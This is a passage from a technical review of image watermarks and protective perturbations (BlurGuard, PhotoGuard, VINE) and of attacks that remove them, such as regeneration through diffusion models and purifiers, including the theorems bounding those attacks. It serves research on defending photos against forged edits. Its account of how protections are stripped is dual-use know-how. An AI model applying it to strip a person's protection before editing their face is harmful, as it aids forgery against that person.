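| Watermark energy the attacker can estimate | 25.5% | 1.9% |
| Squared error left when γ = 1 (2 before the attack) | 1.49 | 1.96 |
| Squared error when the detector's score reaches zero | 5.8 | 101 |

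With the even split, half the power in the fine band comes from the watermark, so the attacker can estimate that part of the watermark fairly well. The coarse band is almost all image, so the attacker can learn very little about the watermark there. With the proportional split, the watermark is equally well hidden in both bands.

The last row shows the squared error when the attacker defeats the detector completely. With the even split, the error rises to 5.8, which is small compared with the image's power of 101. With the proportional watermark, the error is 101, as large as the image's power, because the filter is the same in both bands and can bring the score to zero only by erasing everything.

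In this example, Su and Girod used a stronger watermark than in their experiments. They added watermarks with a thousandth of the photo's power, a typical change of about 2 grey levels, to a standard test photo of a cameraman. They then applied the version of the attack that brings the score to zero. The photo still looked good if the watermark had equal power at all frequencies or used mostly the middle ones. It was noticeably degraded if the watermark favoured low frequencies, and it became almost entirely flat grey if the watermark matched the photo's spectrum.

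### Which assumptions hold for an editor

Su and Girod knew that their rule depended on assuming a fixed detector, one that does not adapt to the attack. In *Fundamental Performance Limits of Power-Spectrum Condition-Compliant Watermarks* (2000), they allowed both the detector and the attack to be optimal, and the matched spectrum was no longer always best. In simulations with simple one-dimensional signals, a watermark with equal power at all frequencies did well when the attacker could accept only slight damage, and the matched one did better when the attacker could accept more. Assuming a fixed reader is more realistic for protective perturbations than for watermarks, because the reader is the editor, which the defender does not control.

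The attack that brings the score to zero matters less for protections. In the even split above, it reverses the sign of the fine band, so the fine half of the watermark cancels the coarse half when the detector adds them up. An editor doesn't add the bands this way, so an attacker who wants a usable photo would choose γ = 1. Even then, a linear filter is limited in the same way as Gaussian blur was on the dog photo, because it can weaken a band that contains a lot of perturbation but can't remove the perturbation and keep the image content there.

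Purifiers are usually not linear. JPEG rounds coefficients, and diffusion purifiers use a neural network that has learned what photographs look like. The Wiener filter is the best possible estimator, linear or not, when images are Gaussian noise with a given spectrum, but photographs contain edges and objects, which a power spectrum does not describe. Su and Girod's matched watermark for the cameraman photo is a texture that does not resemble the photo, and a generative model might distinguish the two even though the watermark's spectrum is right. So the rule's prediction, that protections survive better if their spectrum is closer to the image's, is less certain for diffusion purifiers than for simple filters.

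### BlurGuard's blur and spectrum penalty

BlurGuard starts from a similar idea, that a protection should be hard to distinguish from the image when the attacker does not have the original. It argues that a purifier searches for a more probable image close to the protected one. If the original is more probable than the protected image, the purifier may recover it.

They then compared the power spectra of ordinary photos with those of photos protected by four existing methods: PhotoGuard, Mist, AdvDM (which maximises the denoising network's error) and SDS (a faster relative of AdvDM). All four added too much high-frequency power for a natural image, even though the changes to individual pixels were small. JPEG tends to remove this same fine grain.

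BlurGuard blurs the perturbation before adding it to the photo, and it uses a different amount of blur in each region. A segmentation model first divides the photo into regions, about five on average. With Mᵣ as the mask of region r and G(δ; σᵣ) as the perturbation after a Gaussian blur of width σᵣ, the protected photo is

x̂ = x + Σᵣ Mᵣ · G(δ; σᵣ).

BlurGuard can keep some fine grain in the signal it adds to grass or fur, where the photo already has plenty, and make the signal smoother in the sky, without blurring the photo itself.

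A penalty measures how far the protected photo's spectrum has moved from the original's. BlurGuard sorts the frequencies into bands, from coarse to fine, and computes the average power P_b in each band b. The penalty is the largest relative change in any band:

penalty = max over b of | log( P_b(x̂) / P_b(x) ) |.

This formula gives Su and Girod's condition if the perturbation is uncorrelated with the photo. Their powers then add, and the penalty becomes log(1 + the largest ratio of perturbation to photo power in any band). For a fixed total perturbation power, that largest ratio is lowest when all the ratios are equal. In the two-band example, the penalty is 0.69 for the even split and 0.02 for the proportional one.

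BlurGuard follows the older rule only approximately. It computes its perturbation from the photo, so the two may be correlated. For instance, a change that only shifts patterns sideways can leave the power in every band the same and incur no penalty. The penalty also averages red, green and blue before measuring the spectrum, so it misses colour noise that cancels in the average. A Gaussian blur can only approximate the shape of a photo's spectrum, although Su and Girod found that an approximate match gave a watermark most of the benefit.

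BlurGuard first adds random noise to the photo and adjusts the blur widths over 50 steps to reduce the penalty. It then fixes those widths and adjusts δ over 100 steps to minimise PhotoGuard's encoder loss plus ten times the penalty. The developers separated the two stages because the encoder loss otherwise pulled the blur towards a wider range of frequencies, which made the protection less robust. Protecting one photo takes about 31 seconds on a data-centre graphics card, compared with 9 for PhotoGuard.

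### Results after seven purifiers

BlurGuard's main experiment used Stable Diffusion 1.4 to edit 80 ImageNet photos of animals and objects. It gave every protection a budget of 16/255 and tried seven purifiers on each protected photo, ranging from JPEG to diffusion models. For LPIPS, it kept the worst score for the defender on each photo, as if the attacker always knew which purifier to choose. For FID, it used the single purifier that gave the lowest score over the whole set for each protection, which was JPEG for BlurGuard and the diffusion purifier DiffPure for PhotoGuard, AdvDM and Mist.

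| Protection | FID before | FID after | FID kept | LPIPS before | LPIPS after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PhotoGuard (encoder) | 202.0 | 92.2 | 45.6% | 0.68 | 0.27 |
| AdvDM | 255.6 | 98.3 | 38.5% | 0.69 | 0.30 |
| Mist | 233.7 | 91.0 | 38.9% | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| SDS | 189.0 | 91.5 | 48.4% | 0.67 | 0.26 |
| BlurGuard | 116.2 | 107.9 | 92.9% | 0.36 | 0.32 |

*BlurGuard* emphasises the 92.9%, but that percentage is high partly because BlurGuard's FID before purification is only 116, compared with 189 to 256 for the other methods. After purification, it leads the next best method by about 10% (107.9 against 98.3). On LPIPS the lead is only 0.02, and scores vary between photos by about 0.08. FID is also unreliable here because calculating it means estimating how thousands of network features vary together from just 80 images.

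PSNR is less useful in this experiment because it barely differs between a working protection and a broken one. For PhotoGuard, the PSNR between edits of the protected photos and edits of the clean photos was 28.1 dB before purification and 29.9 dB in the worst case after it. Both figures are well above what other papers report even for nearly unharmed edits, so these scores must be on a different scale.

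The experiment also has no control for how much purifiers shift edits of unprotected photos. Four of the seven purifiers raised BlurGuard's FID, with PDM-Pure raising it to 149.4. The developers explain that purifiers suppress high frequencies, which BlurGuard hardly uses, and so move the photo further from the original. If so, some of the score measures damage by the purifier rather than protection, and edits of purified, unprotected photos would show how much.

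Tang and Bharati (2026) include a control of this sort in *PREEMPT*, which measures how similar images remain to the originals after instruction-based edits. Similarity fell from 1.00 to 0.73 for unprotected images and to 0.45 for images protected by PhotoGuard, so the edit alone accounts for about half of the fall for PhotoGuard images. They tested four protections and four watermarks, but not BlurGuard.

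If the missing control meant subtracting the same amount from every FID after purification, BlurGuard's percentage lead would be larger. Subtracting 50, for example, would leave 57.9 for BlurGuard and 48.3 for AdvDM, a lead of 20%. But the amount probably differs between purifiers. BlurGuard's score comes from JPEG and AdvDM's from DiffPure, so the true lead could be larger or smaller than 10%.

### Is the weaker start a price of the rule?

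In Su and Girod's model, matching the watermark's spectrum to the image's does not weaken detection before an attack, because the detector's expected score equals the watermark's total power, whichever frequencies it uses. An editor has no such detector, and its encoder may react much more strongly to some patterns than to others, which the model leaves out. When the frequencies were unconstrained, gradient descent produced fine patterns, presumably because these changed the encoder's output most. If so, forcing the perturbation towards coarse patterns would make it weaker even before an attack.

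BlurGuard's perturbation is also smaller than PhotoGuard's. Its protected photos have a PSNR of 31.1 dB, compared with 28.2 dB for PhotoGuard, which corresponds to a typical change of 7 grey levels instead of 10. Both methods had the same limit on how much each pixel could change, but blurring averages neighbouring values, so BlurGuard's perturbation has about half the power. Su and Girod compare watermarks of equal power. Without a similar comparison here, it is hard to tell how much of BlurGuard's weaker initial protection comes from its choice of frequencies rather than its lower power.

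BlurGuard does not always start out weaker, either. The BlurGuard paper also tests inpainting on 80 face photos, where the perturbation covers only the face. Before purification, BlurGuard had an FID of 162.9, close to PhotoGuard's 171.0 and DiffusionGuard's 164.8 and above the three other methods. All seven purifiers increased BlurGuard's score, so the attacker did best by not purifying, whereas purification lowered the next best method's score to 133.8. BlurGuard's lead is much clearer here than in the main experiment.

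Combining BlurGuard with other protections gives further evidence that the blur helps. Adding it to Mist raised the FID after purification from 91.0 to 137.9 and improved the PSNR of the protected photos from 28.6 to 32.3 dB. The perturbation became smaller, yet more of its effect survived, as the watermarking rule would predict. With AdvDM, the FID rose only slightly, from 98.3 to 101.8.

The developers also varied the blur while keeping the penalty. The table gives the FID after purification and the PSNR of the protected photos.

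| Version of BlurGuard | FID after purification | PSNR of protected photo |
|---|---|---|
| No blur | 65.9 | 32.9 dB |
| Fixed blur, σ = 0.5 | 79.7 | 31.9 dB |
| Fixed blur, σ = 1.0 | 94.0 | 31.6 dB |
| One learned blur for the whole photo | 96.6 | 31.1 dB |
| Learned blur per region | 107.9 | 31.1 dB |
| Learned blur per region, no penalty while computing δ | 114.0 | 31.1 dB |

The order of the first five rows fits the rule, although the more successful versions also have somewhat larger perturbations. The comparison between one blur and several is the cleanest because the PSNR stays the same. Using several blurs also goes beyond Su and Girod's model, which treats the whole image as having one spectrum.

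The last row is harder to reconcile with the rule. Without the penalty in the second stage, the perturbation matches the photo's spectrum less closely, yet more protection remains after purification at the same PSNR. The fine patterns may add more protection at the start than the purifiers remove. That version's score before purification would settle the matter, but the developers do not report it. Dropping the penalty did make the photos look less like the originals, lowering SSIM, a measure of structural similarity, from 0.93 to 0.69. The penalty therefore seems to matter more for hiding the perturbation than for making it survive, and most of the resistance to purifiers comes from the blur.

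### Other editing tasks and later attacks

BlurGuard's lead depends on the task and the model. In each row below, the developers computed the protection for the model that later did the editing. The scores are again the lowest FID after purification.

| Test | BlurGuard | Best other method |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4, budget 16/255 | 107.9 | 98.3 (AdvDM) |
| Stable Diffusion 1.4, budget 8/255 | 84.4 | 83.3 (AdvDM) |
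| Stable Diffusion 1.4, photos of 256 × 256 pixels | 121.8 | 96.3 (Mist) |
| Stable Diffusion 1.4, photos of 128 × 128 pixels | 155.3 | 118.4 (Mist) |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 154.5 | 145.3 (PhotoGuard) |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 125.3 | 121.6 (PhotoGuard) |
| FLUX.1-dev | 85.2 | 84.1 (Mist) |
| Inpainting of face photos | 162.9 | 133.8 (SDS) |
| Instruction-based editing (InstructPix2Pix) | 138.2 | 123.5 (Mist) |
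| Imitating an artist's style (textual inversion) | 181.9 | 194.0 (Mist) |

The lead is largest on small photos and in inpainting. It shrinks from 10% on Stable Diffusion 1.4 to about 1% on FLUX.1-dev, and it disappears in style imitation, where Mist does better. Halving the budget removes most of the lead. A better-fitted spectrum evidently does not help much if the perturbation has little effect on the model.

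BlurGuard scored close to its competitors when the developers computed the protection on Stable Diffusion 1.4 and edited the images with a different model. It scored higher than AdvDM on Stable Diffusion 2.1 (153.1 against 150.8) and higher than PhotoGuard on FLUX.1-dev (74.3 against 72.6), but slightly lower than Mist on Stable Diffusion 3.5 (117.7 against 120.2).

BlurGuard did much worse in a later test in *MIRAGE*, a paper that proposes protecting photos by triggering the safety filters of commercial editors. *MIRAGE* computed BlurGuard's perturbations on an open FLUX.2 model with a budget of 16/255 and submitted the photos to GPT-Image-2, Gemini 3.1 Flash Image and Grok Imagine. BlurGuard failed to stop the edits, as did the other protections aimed at the generative model. The edits succeeded without purification, so this failure concerns the change from one editing model to another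 and does not test whether the perturbation's spectrum makes it hard to remove.

No published purifier yet seems to be designed specifically against BlurGuard. This gap matters because Su and Girod's attacker knows the watermark's spectrum and builds the best filter for it, while BlurGuard's attacker only chooses among seven existing purifiers. Many of these purifiers work best on fine noise, which BlurGuard avoids.

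Work on image classifiers suggests that a different purifier could succeed. *TARO* (2026) tests a low-frequency attack on a classifier of small images. The classifier's accuracy fell to 0% with either of two standard diffusion purifiers, but stayed at about 90% with the purifier that the paper proposes. Recognising an object is easier than restoring a photo well enough to edit it, so the result may not carry over to photos protected against editing.

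## The regeneration theorem for watermarks, applied to protected images

Su and Girod's attacker has to know the watermark's power spectrum, but Zhao and colleagues studied one who knows nothing about the watermark. In this attack, called regeneration, the attacker adds random noise to the image and uses a generative model to rebuild a clean picture. They proved that with enough noise, no detector, including any future one, can find the watermark afterwards. The proof doesn't depend on which program reads the rebuilt image, so it can be extended to diffusion editors. Its usefulness for predicting whether image protections will fail depends on how much noise is needed.

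### Noise first, then reconstruction

The attack turns a watermarked image x_w into

x̂ = A(φ(x_w) + σ · n).

Here φ is an embedding, which represents the image as a list of numbers, and n is a list of independent draws from a standard normal distribution. The attacker chooses the noise level σ. The noise hides the watermark and some of the image's fine detail, and the regeneration program A then fills in plausible detail.

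Zhao and colleagues built three versions. The simplest works directly on the pixels, so φ changes nothing and A is an ordinary denoising program. The second uses a variational autoencoder (VAE), a pair of networks that compress an image and reconstruct it. A VAE's encoder already adds some noise of its own, so the attacker adds none. The third uses Stable Diffusion. Its encoder produces a latent z₀, and the attack mixes it with noise:

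z = √α · z₀ + √(1 − α) · n.

The model then denoises z and decodes the result. The image is unchanged at α = 1, and nothing of it remains at α = 0. Dividing the equation by √α gives the general form above, with σ = √((1 − α)/α). Zhao and colleagues applied between 10 and 200 of the model's 1,000 noise steps, so σ ranged from 0.10 to 0.57.

### The bound on missed watermarks

Zhao and colleagues measure removal by the errors it forces on detectors. An attack has a certified level of removal, given by a function f, if every detector with a false alarm rate of ε₁ misses at least a share f(ε₁) of the attacked watermarked images. "Every detector" includes those that hold the secret key. Their theorem gives the function:

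share missed ≥ Φ( Φ⁻¹(1 − ε₁) − LΔ/σ ).

Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z, and Φ⁻¹ reverses it. Δ is the distance between the original and watermarked images, found by squaring the change to every value, adding the squares over the whole image and taking the square root. L measures how much the embedding stretches or shrinks this distance:

‖φ(x_w) − φ(x)‖ ≤ L · ‖x_w − x‖.

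If the attack works directly on the pixels, L is 1. The fraction LΔ/σ is the size of the watermark in the embedding relative to the noise.

Suppose a detector may raise false alarms on at most 1% of unmarked images and LΔ/σ = 1. The bound is then Φ(Φ⁻¹(0.99) − 1) ≈ Φ(2.33 − 1) ≈ 0.91, so any detector misses at least about 91% of the watermarked images, compared with 99% for random guessing.

| LΔ/σ | Least share of watermarks missed, at 1% false alarms |
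|---|---|
| 0.5 | 97% |
| 1 | 91% |
| 2 | 63% |
| 3 | 25% |
| 4 | 4.7% |

The guarantee fades quickly. A watermark four times as strong, with the same noise, lowers the guaranteed share from 91% to under 5%.

### Why no detector can do better

The proof considers the easiest case for the detector, in which it has both the original and the watermarked image and only has to decide which of them went through the attack. Adding noise turns each embedding into a round cloud of possible points. The two clouds have the same shape, and their centres are at most LΔ apart. Only a point's position along the line between the centres helps to tell the clouds apart, since the noise in every perpendicular direction is the same for both.

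The problem is now to decide which of two normal distributions, each with standard deviation σ, a single number came from. The best test is a cutoff, according to the Neyman–Pearson lemma. To keep false alarms at 1%, the cutoff has to lie 2.33 standard deviations above the first mean. If the second mean is only one standard deviation above the first, 91% of its draws fall below the cutoff.

The reconstruction can't make the detector's task easier, because A works only from the noisy embedding and can't restore the information the noise removed about which cloud a point came from. The same holds for anything done to the image later. Zhao and colleagues took this argument from differential privacy, a field that uses noise to hide whether a particular person's record is in a dataset.

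An embedding helps the attacker when it discards what the watermark changed. For example, rounding away the least significant bits gives L = 0 for a watermark hidden in those bits. Zhao and colleagues expect neural encoders to help similarly, because one trained on natural images keeps natural content and suppresses artificial noise. They illustrate this with a projection onto fewer dimensions. Stable Diffusion's latent for a 512 by 512 image has 16,384 values, 48 times fewer than the image. If its encoder acted like a projection, random noise would shrink by a factor of √48, so L would be about 1/7.

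### The guarantee on image quality

Removing a watermark is easy if the attacker doesn't mind ruining the picture, so Zhao and colleagues proved a second theorem. Suppose the attack, when applied to the unmarked original, returns a picture within some distance ξ of that original, except with probability δ. When applied to the watermarked image, it also returns a picture within ξ of the unmarked original, except with a larger probability δ̃. Writing r for LΔ/σ, they give this probability as

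δ̃ = min over v of { δ · eᵛ + Φ(r/2 − v/r) − eᵛ · Φ(−r/2 − v/r) }.

Working out the minimum gives a simpler expression:

δ̃ = Φ( Φ⁻¹(δ) + r ).

For r = 1, a failure rate of 1% on clean images can rise to at most 9% on watermarked ones. This limit restates the first theorem. If the attack spoiled watermarked images much more often than clean ones, someone could detect the watermark by checking for spoiled images, which the first theorem rules out.

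The second theorem doesn't guarantee that the picture will look good. The distance ξ usually grows with the noise, and a model that rebuilds clean photos badly will also rebuild watermarked ones badly.

### Experiments on watermarks

Zhao and colleagues attacked 500 photos from MS-COCO, a standard set of everyday scenes, and 500 images generated by Stable Diffusion. Regeneration removed over 99% of the DwtDctSvd, RivaGAN and SSL watermarks. At equal removal rates, it also preserved the pictures better than brightness changes, blur, added noise or JPEG compression. The VAE versions scored well on PSNR but left the images somewhat blurred. StegaStamp was the hardest to remove, and only the diffusion version with substantial noise succeeded. StegaStamp's resistance and the survival of Tree-Ring both fit the theorem, because StegaStamp changes the image most and Tree-Ring is a semantic watermark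 that changes the picture's visible content.

Saberi, Sadasivan and colleagues (2023), in *Robustness of AI-Image Detectors*, proved a closely related theorem at about the same time. It bounds the two error rates together:

share missed + false alarm rate ≥ 1 − erf( W / (2√2 · σ) ).

Here erf is the Gauss error function, and W is the smallest average distance between watermarked and unmarked images over all ways of pairing them. The tests used 100 ImageNet photos of 256 by 256 pixels and a diffusion model that works directly on pixels. The table gives the distance each watermark moves an image from the original, measured in pixels and in an autoencoder's latent space. The last three columns give the AUROC, the probability that the detector scores a random watermarked image above a random unmarked one, which is 0.5 for a useless detector. The share of the model's noise steps that the attack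 applies is t.

| Watermark | Distance in pixels | Distance in latent | AUROC, t = 0.1 | AUROC, t = 0.2 | AUROC, t = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RivaGAN | 4.2 | 8.5 | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| DwtDctSvd | 5.5 | 6.7 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| WatermarkDM | 7.3 | 13.8 | 0.88 | 0.64 | 0.57 |
| StegaStamp | 17.4 | 118.2 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.78 |

StegaStamp again lasted longest, but the attacks that weakened it also degraded the images. With t = 0.3, the attacked images had a PSNR of only about 24 dB, and Saberi and colleagues warn that the attack may alter images too much for some uses. They also tried to recover the watermarks by blurring, compressing or purifying the attacked images before detection. For RivaGAN at t = 0.2, each of these attempts left the AUROC at about 0.6. This is expected from the proof, because later processing can't restore lost information.

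The latent column conflicts with the idea that neural encoders shrink watermarks. Dividing latent distance by pixel distance gives an L of about 2 for RivaGAN and 7 for StegaStamp, whereas Zhao and colleagues report that encoding substantially reduced the distances they measured. The two teams used different encoders, and the scale of a latent is arbitrary, so L is meaningful only when σ is in the same units. Comparing two watermarks in the same latent avoids this problem. StegaStamp is about 4 times as far from the original as RivaGAN in pixels but 14 times as far in the latent, which would make it especially hard to hide by adding noise to the latent.

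Some newer watermarks survive regeneration without being nearly as visible as StegaStamp. Lu, Zhou and colleagues (2024) trained one called VINE in *Robust Watermarking Using Generative Priors Against Image Editing*, and its more robust version has a PSNR of 37.3 dB. After diffusion regeneration with 60 to 240 noise steps, the detector found that version in 99.7% of images, at a false alarm rate of 0.1%. *PP-Mark* (2026) reports that TrustMark, another neural watermark, was detected in 85% of images after 30 steps, 63% after 60 and 39% after 100. In the same test, InvisMark was almost entirely lost after 30 steps.

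### How much noise the guarantee needs

VINE's survival doesn't contradict the theorem, because the theorem requires far more noise than these attacks use. Δ adds up the changes over the whole image, while σ is the noise on a single value. RivaGAN's distance of 4.2 comes from changes of about 1% of the brightness range, spread over nearly 200,000 values. To reach LΔ/σ = 1 in pixel space, the attacker would have to add noise with a standard deviation of 4.2 to pixels that run from 0 to 1, which would leave little besides the picture's coarsest layout.

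For a watermark of 1 grey level under noise of 10 levels, Δ/σ is 89, which is the number of standard deviations by which a detector with the key recognises the watermark. The minimum share of misses that the theorem guarantees is therefore practically zero.

Zhao and colleagues plot a case where the guarantee is strong. For DwtDctSvd, they set L = 1 and σ = 1.16Δ, which implies that any detector with a 1% false alarm rate misses at least 93% of the watermarks. The real detector missed even more. But DwtDctSvd has a PSNR of 39.4 dB, which means a Δ of about 9.5 on a 512 by 512 photo. σ would then have to be about 11, while their strongest diffusion attack has a σ of 0.57. The plot probably uses a different scale for Δ than the theorem does, perhaps an average per value. If so, it doesn't show that the guarantee applies at practical noise levels.

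RivaGAN's detector fails at much lower noise than the theorem requires. On the noise schedule that Saberi and colleagues use to illustrate their bound, t = 0.2 corresponds to a σ of about 0.7. W/σ is then about 6, and the theorem's lower bound on the sum of the two error rates is under half a percent, yet the detector was already close to chance. It doesn't have the original image, and its developers did not train it to recognise what is left after a diffusion model has redrawn the details.

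Lu and colleagues provide further evidence that random noise isn't always essential. They tested a deterministic form of regeneration, in which the diffusion model runs backwards from the image to a noisy version and then forwards again without adding fresh noise. Zhao and colleagues' proof needs the randomness, but leaving it out barely changed the results for some watermarks. The detector found RivaGAN in 12.5% of images, compared with 10.1% after the random attack, and StegaStamp in about 92%, compared with 91%. Results for other watermarks changed more, in both directions. Without the random noise, detection of TrustMark rose from 9% to 34%, while detection of PIMoG, another neural watermark, fell from 83% to 71%. For RivaGAN at least, the reconstruction itself seems to remove much of the watermark. The theorem correctly implies that stronger signals need more noise, but the removal rates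 in these experiments depend on the particular detectors and generative models.

### From detectors to editors

Zhao and colleagues do not discuss protective perturbations, so applying their theorem to editors is an inference, though a short one. Suppose someone regenerates a protected photo and gives only the result to an editor. The edit then depends only on the regenerated image, the prompt and a random seed, and neither the prompt nor the seed depends on whether the photo was protected. By the same argument as before, no test on the edit can tell protected photos from clean ones better than the theorem allows.

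"The edit failed" is one such test, whoever does the judging. Let p be the probability that an edit fails when somebody regenerates and edits the clean photo. For the protected photo, the probability is at most

Φ( Φ⁻¹(p) + LΔ/σ ),

where Δ is now the size of the protective perturbation. If LΔ/σ = 1 and edits of the regenerated clean photo fail 1% of the time, edits of the regenerated protected photo fail at most 9% of the time. A starting rate of 10% could rise to at most 39%. These limits apply to every editor and every kind of perturbation, including ones computed for an editor that doesn't exist yet.

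The comparison is with a clean photo that has also been regenerated, not with an untouched one. Heavy noise might change a person's face so much that the edit is useless to a forger. Both probabilities would then be high, and the regeneration would have accidentally protected the person. The theorem on image quality helps here only if the model rebuilds clean photos well at the chosen noise level.

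Protective perturbations are also stronger than most watermarks. PhotoGuard at its usual budget has about four times the amplitude of RivaGAN, so noise that brings LΔ/σ down to 1 for RivaGAN leaves it at about 4 for PhotoGuard. The failure rate of edits could then rise from 1% to as much as 95%, which makes the guarantee almost useless. On a 512 by 512 photo, PhotoGuard's perturbation has a Δ of about 34. No attacker would add noise with a standard deviation that large to pixels that run from 0 to 1.

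A protection can fail even when the theorem guarantees nothing, as RivaGAN's watermark did at t = 0.2. RivaGAN's detector is much worse than an ideal detector at exploiting a faint trace, and an editing model should usually be worse still. If so, attackers should be able to restore editing with much less noise than the theorem requires, and with less than they would need against a watermark of the same strength. Only experiments with real purifiers on protected photos can test this prediction.

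### When the encoder amplifies the perturbation

L may differ greatly between watermarks and protections. Zhao and colleagues observe that neural networks are vulnerable to adversarial examples, so a neural encoder could have an L far above 1 for some perturbations. They suggest that future watermarks could be designed to exploit this. Such a watermark would resist regeneration through that encoder but would be no more resistant to attacks that don't use a neural embedding. PhotoGuard's encoder version already exploits this sensitivity.

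Measurements confirm that protections exploit the encoder. In *Toward effective protection against diffusion based mimicry through score distillation*, Xue, Liang and colleagues (2023) examined AdvDM, PhotoGuard and Mist on anime, artworks, landscapes and portraits, and found that the latent changed by up to ten times as much as the pixels, after normalising both scales. *CAT* (2025) likewise found that every protection it evaluated moved the latent further than random noise with the same budget did.

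The factor of ten can't be used directly as L, because Xue and colleagues compare the largest change to any single value, while the theorem uses total distances, and the latent has 48 times fewer values. If every latent value changed ten times as much as every pixel value, the total distance would grow by a factor of 10/√48, or about 1.4. That is still ten times the 1/7 that applies to random noise under a projection, and a tenfold increase in L requires ten times as much noise for the same guarantee.

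*VOID* (Qiu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the encoder quite differently. A VAE encoder outputs a mean and a variance, then draws the latent at random from the normal distribution they define. The paper estimates how strongly each output reacts to changes in the image, using five encoders. For Stable Diffusion 1 it gives constants of 0.67 for the mean and 5.6 for the variance, and concludes that the mean weakens protections. If 0.67 held for every perturbation, the mean could never change by more than the image does. The constant may describe typical perturbations rather than the worst ones, or the two teams' results may differ because they scale pixels and latents differently.

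An attacker can avoid much of this problem because L in the theorem is a property of the regeneration program, not the editor. Even if the editor's encoder is extremely sensitive to the perturbation, L is exactly 1 when the attacker regenerates the photo in pixel space. If the attacker instead used a model with a different encoder, L would depend on how well the perturbation transfers to that encoder, and would usually be lower than for the encoder the defender attacked.

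Attacking the denoising network is much harder than attacking the encoder. Xue and colleagues tried perturbing the latent directly, allowing changes nearly ten times the usual limit for pixels, and the network still predicted the noise reasonably well. *Towards Robust Defense against Customization via Protective Perturbation Resistant to Diffusion-based Purification* (2025) also found that attacks were much weaker without gradients from the encoder. Pixel-space diffusion models have no encoder, and *Pixel is a Barrier* (2024) reports that existing protections fail against them. A defender therefore can't easily design a perturbation that disrupts both the editor and a pixel-space regenerator.

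### Editing as accidental watermark removal

Diffusion editors that add noise to a photo's latent and then denoise it carry out Zhao and colleagues' third attack, but with a prompt that describes a change to the photo. Editing this way therefore tends to remove watermarks even when nobody intends it.

Lu and colleagues tested eleven existing watermarks, along with VINE, on 512 by 512 images. For four of these watermarks, the table shows how often the detector still found the watermark, at a false alarm rate of 0.1%. Each figure is an average across several levels of difficulty.

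| Treatment | RivaGAN | TrustMark | StegaStamp | VINE (robust version) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regeneration with random noise | 10% | 9% | 91% | 99.7% |
| InstructPix2Pix, whole image | 6% | 78% | 94% | 97% |
| UltraEdit, whole image | 4% | 43% | 51% | 87% |
| UltraEdit, masked region only | 34% | 77% | 99% | over 99.9% |
| Turning the image into a video | 3% | 40% | 31% | 36% |

Redrawing the whole image nearly always removed the RivaGAN watermark. StegaStamp survived InstructPix2Pix but disappeared from about half the images after UltraEdit, a newer editor that follows instructions more closely. All four watermarks did better when UltraEdit changed only a masked region, since the rest of the picture and its watermark stayed the same. Converting images to video damaged StegaStamp and VINE the most, probably because objects and the camera move between frames.

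Lu and colleagues tested what editing removes by adding ring-shaped patterns to the frequency spectrum of 1,000 images and then editing them. Most editing methods erased patterns at middle and high frequencies but left low-frequency ones largely intact, much as blurring does. VINE's training therefore included heavy blurring, which favored watermarks at low frequencies. This helps explain how VINE's watermarks can survive editing better than StegaStamp's despite changing pixels much less.

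A protective perturbation passes through the same editor, so the editor's noise might remove it too. Qiu and colleagues argue that this is a fundamental weakness of existing protections. If the perturbation shifts the latent by δ_z, the noisy latent is

z_t = √α · (z₀ + δ_z) + √(1 − α) · n.

According to them, at step 700 of 1,000, a common setting for substantial edits, the protective shift shrinks to about a fifth of its size. But the factor √α also multiplies z₀, so the photo's content shrinks by the same proportion. The noise makes the shift harder to distinguish but doesn't separate it from the photo.

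An attack on the encoder can work when a watermark would not survive, because the editor adds its noise only after encoding, when the protection has already altered the latent. If PhotoGuard has made a portrait's latent resemble that of a gray rectangle, the denoising network receives a noisy version of that altered latent and can recover only what is left of the portrait. Xue and colleagues found evidence for this when they encoded protected images and decoded them again without any noise or denoising. The results already had the same blurring, colours or target patterns as the finished edits.

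The theorem also covers this situation, with the editor's encoder as φ and the editing noise as σ. Suppose the protection shifts a latent of 16,384 values by the latent's length. Guo and colleagues measured a larger shift, 1.54 lengths, for their best perturbation on one photo. If the values have a typical size of 1, the shift is 128. Even a σ of 5, several times more noise than in Zhao and colleagues' strongest attack, would leave a ratio of shift to σ of about 26. Editing noise therefore can't be guaranteed to hide such a shift, and the outcome depends on how the network handles it.

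Many protections don't move the latent that far. Qiu and colleagues compared protected and clean latents for existing methods with a budget of 8/255 and found an average cosine similarity of about 0.65, where 1 means they point in the same direction. This leaves much of the original content for the network to recover. They then varied the editing noise and measured the effect of three protections by FID, where a high value means strong protection.

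| Protection | Step 100 | Step 300 | Step 500 | Step 700 | Step 900 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACE | 168 | 142 | 57 | 21 | 10 |
| Smooth | 127 | 148 | 158 | 124 | 7 |
| VOID | 286 | 293 | 296 | 301 | 306 |

ACE fades steadily, as expected from the regeneration argument. Smooth lasts much longer because its developers computed it for the later steps, where editing noise is stronger. By step 900, so little of the photo remains that edits of clean and protected photos would look alike anyway, so the low scores there matter less. Editing from that much noise produces a mostly new picture, which is of little use to someone who wants to keep a victim's face.

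VOID gets around the noise by attacking the encoder's variance output. It makes the encoder draw the latent from a very wide distribution, so the latent is close to random before editing begins. It also weakens the signal that steers denoising towards the prompt. Zhao and colleagues assume in their proof that the attack adds the same noise to both images, and they concede that the proof doesn't strictly cover VAEs, whose noise depends on the image. VOID exploits this dependence. An editor that used only the mean output would avoid the attack on the variance, but not the weakening of the prompt signal.

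Instruction-based editors such as InstructPix2Pix instead start from fresh noise and use the photo's latent at every denoising step without adding noise to it. This may be why TrustMark survived InstructPix2Pix in 78% of images but regeneration in only 9%. If a protection has shifted the latent, the editor's noise doesn't weaken that shift, so an attacker who wants to weaken it has to treat the photo before the editor encodes it.

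## Diffusion purification of protected images

If an editor is less sensitive than a watermark detector to a faint trace, attackers should be able to strip a protection with far less noise than the regeneration theorem requires. Researchers have tested this on protected images since 2023. Most experiments involve a forger who trains a model on protected pictures to imitate an artist's style or a person's face, and fewer involve editing a single photo.

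### How the purifiers differ

DiffPure, a method from 2022, regenerates images with a pixel-space diffusion model. It was designed to help classifiers recognise adversarial examples, which small changes to the picture don't interfere with, but such changes are a problem for somebody who wants to edit the picture. With few noise steps, DiffPure leaves part of the perturbation in place, and with many it redraws details. Its usual models also work at 256 by 256 pixels, whereas Stable Diffusion usually works at 512 by 512 or more.

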